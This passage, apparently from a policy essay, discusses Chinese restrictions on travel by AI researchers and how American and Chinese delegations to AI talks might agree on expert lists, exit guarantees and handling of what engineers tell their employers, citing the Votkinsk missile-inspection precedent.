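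Chinese authorities also appear to limit travel by AI staff who hold no secret post. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities on their return. The officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might have one detained as a bargaining chip, as when Canada arrested the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou in 2018 at American request. The Information reported around the same time that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, an AI company that Meta was buying, from leaving the country during a review of the sale.

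These limits seem to come largely from private instructions, so it is hard to say how many people they cover. They mean that any engineer from a Chinese company who attends talks in Geneva is there because the state chose to send them. The Americans can infer very little from an engineer's absence, since the engineer may have been willing to come but unable to leave China.

### Could both delegations follow the same rules?

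Identical clearance rules are unrealistic because neither government would open its vetting files to the other or rewrite its own secrecy law for one set of talks. They could more easily agree on conduct that both can see. Each delegation could name its company experts and their employers in advance, keep the same papers inside the room and give the joint record the same protection.

The missile treaty that put American inspectors at Votkinsk offers a precedent for solving the travel problem. The two governments exchanged lists of inspectors in advance. Each could object to names on the other's list only on limited grounds, and had to issue visas to the rest. An AI agreement could use a similar list of technical experts and add a promise from each government to let its own people leave. This promise would matter more for China, but the Americans would also have to promise not to arrest a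 listed expert during the talks.

The two countries would find it much harder to match each other's rules on what the experts may tell their employers. The United States could sue a lab that misused what its engineer had heard, and Chinese diplomats could follow the case in the newspapers. China might punish one of its labs severely or not at all, and the Americans would probably never find out which. Chinese law also requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so an engineer would find it hard to refuse to tell the security services what the Americans had said. American negotiators would be wise to speak in front of a Chinese lab's engineer on the assumption that anything they say may reach the lab.
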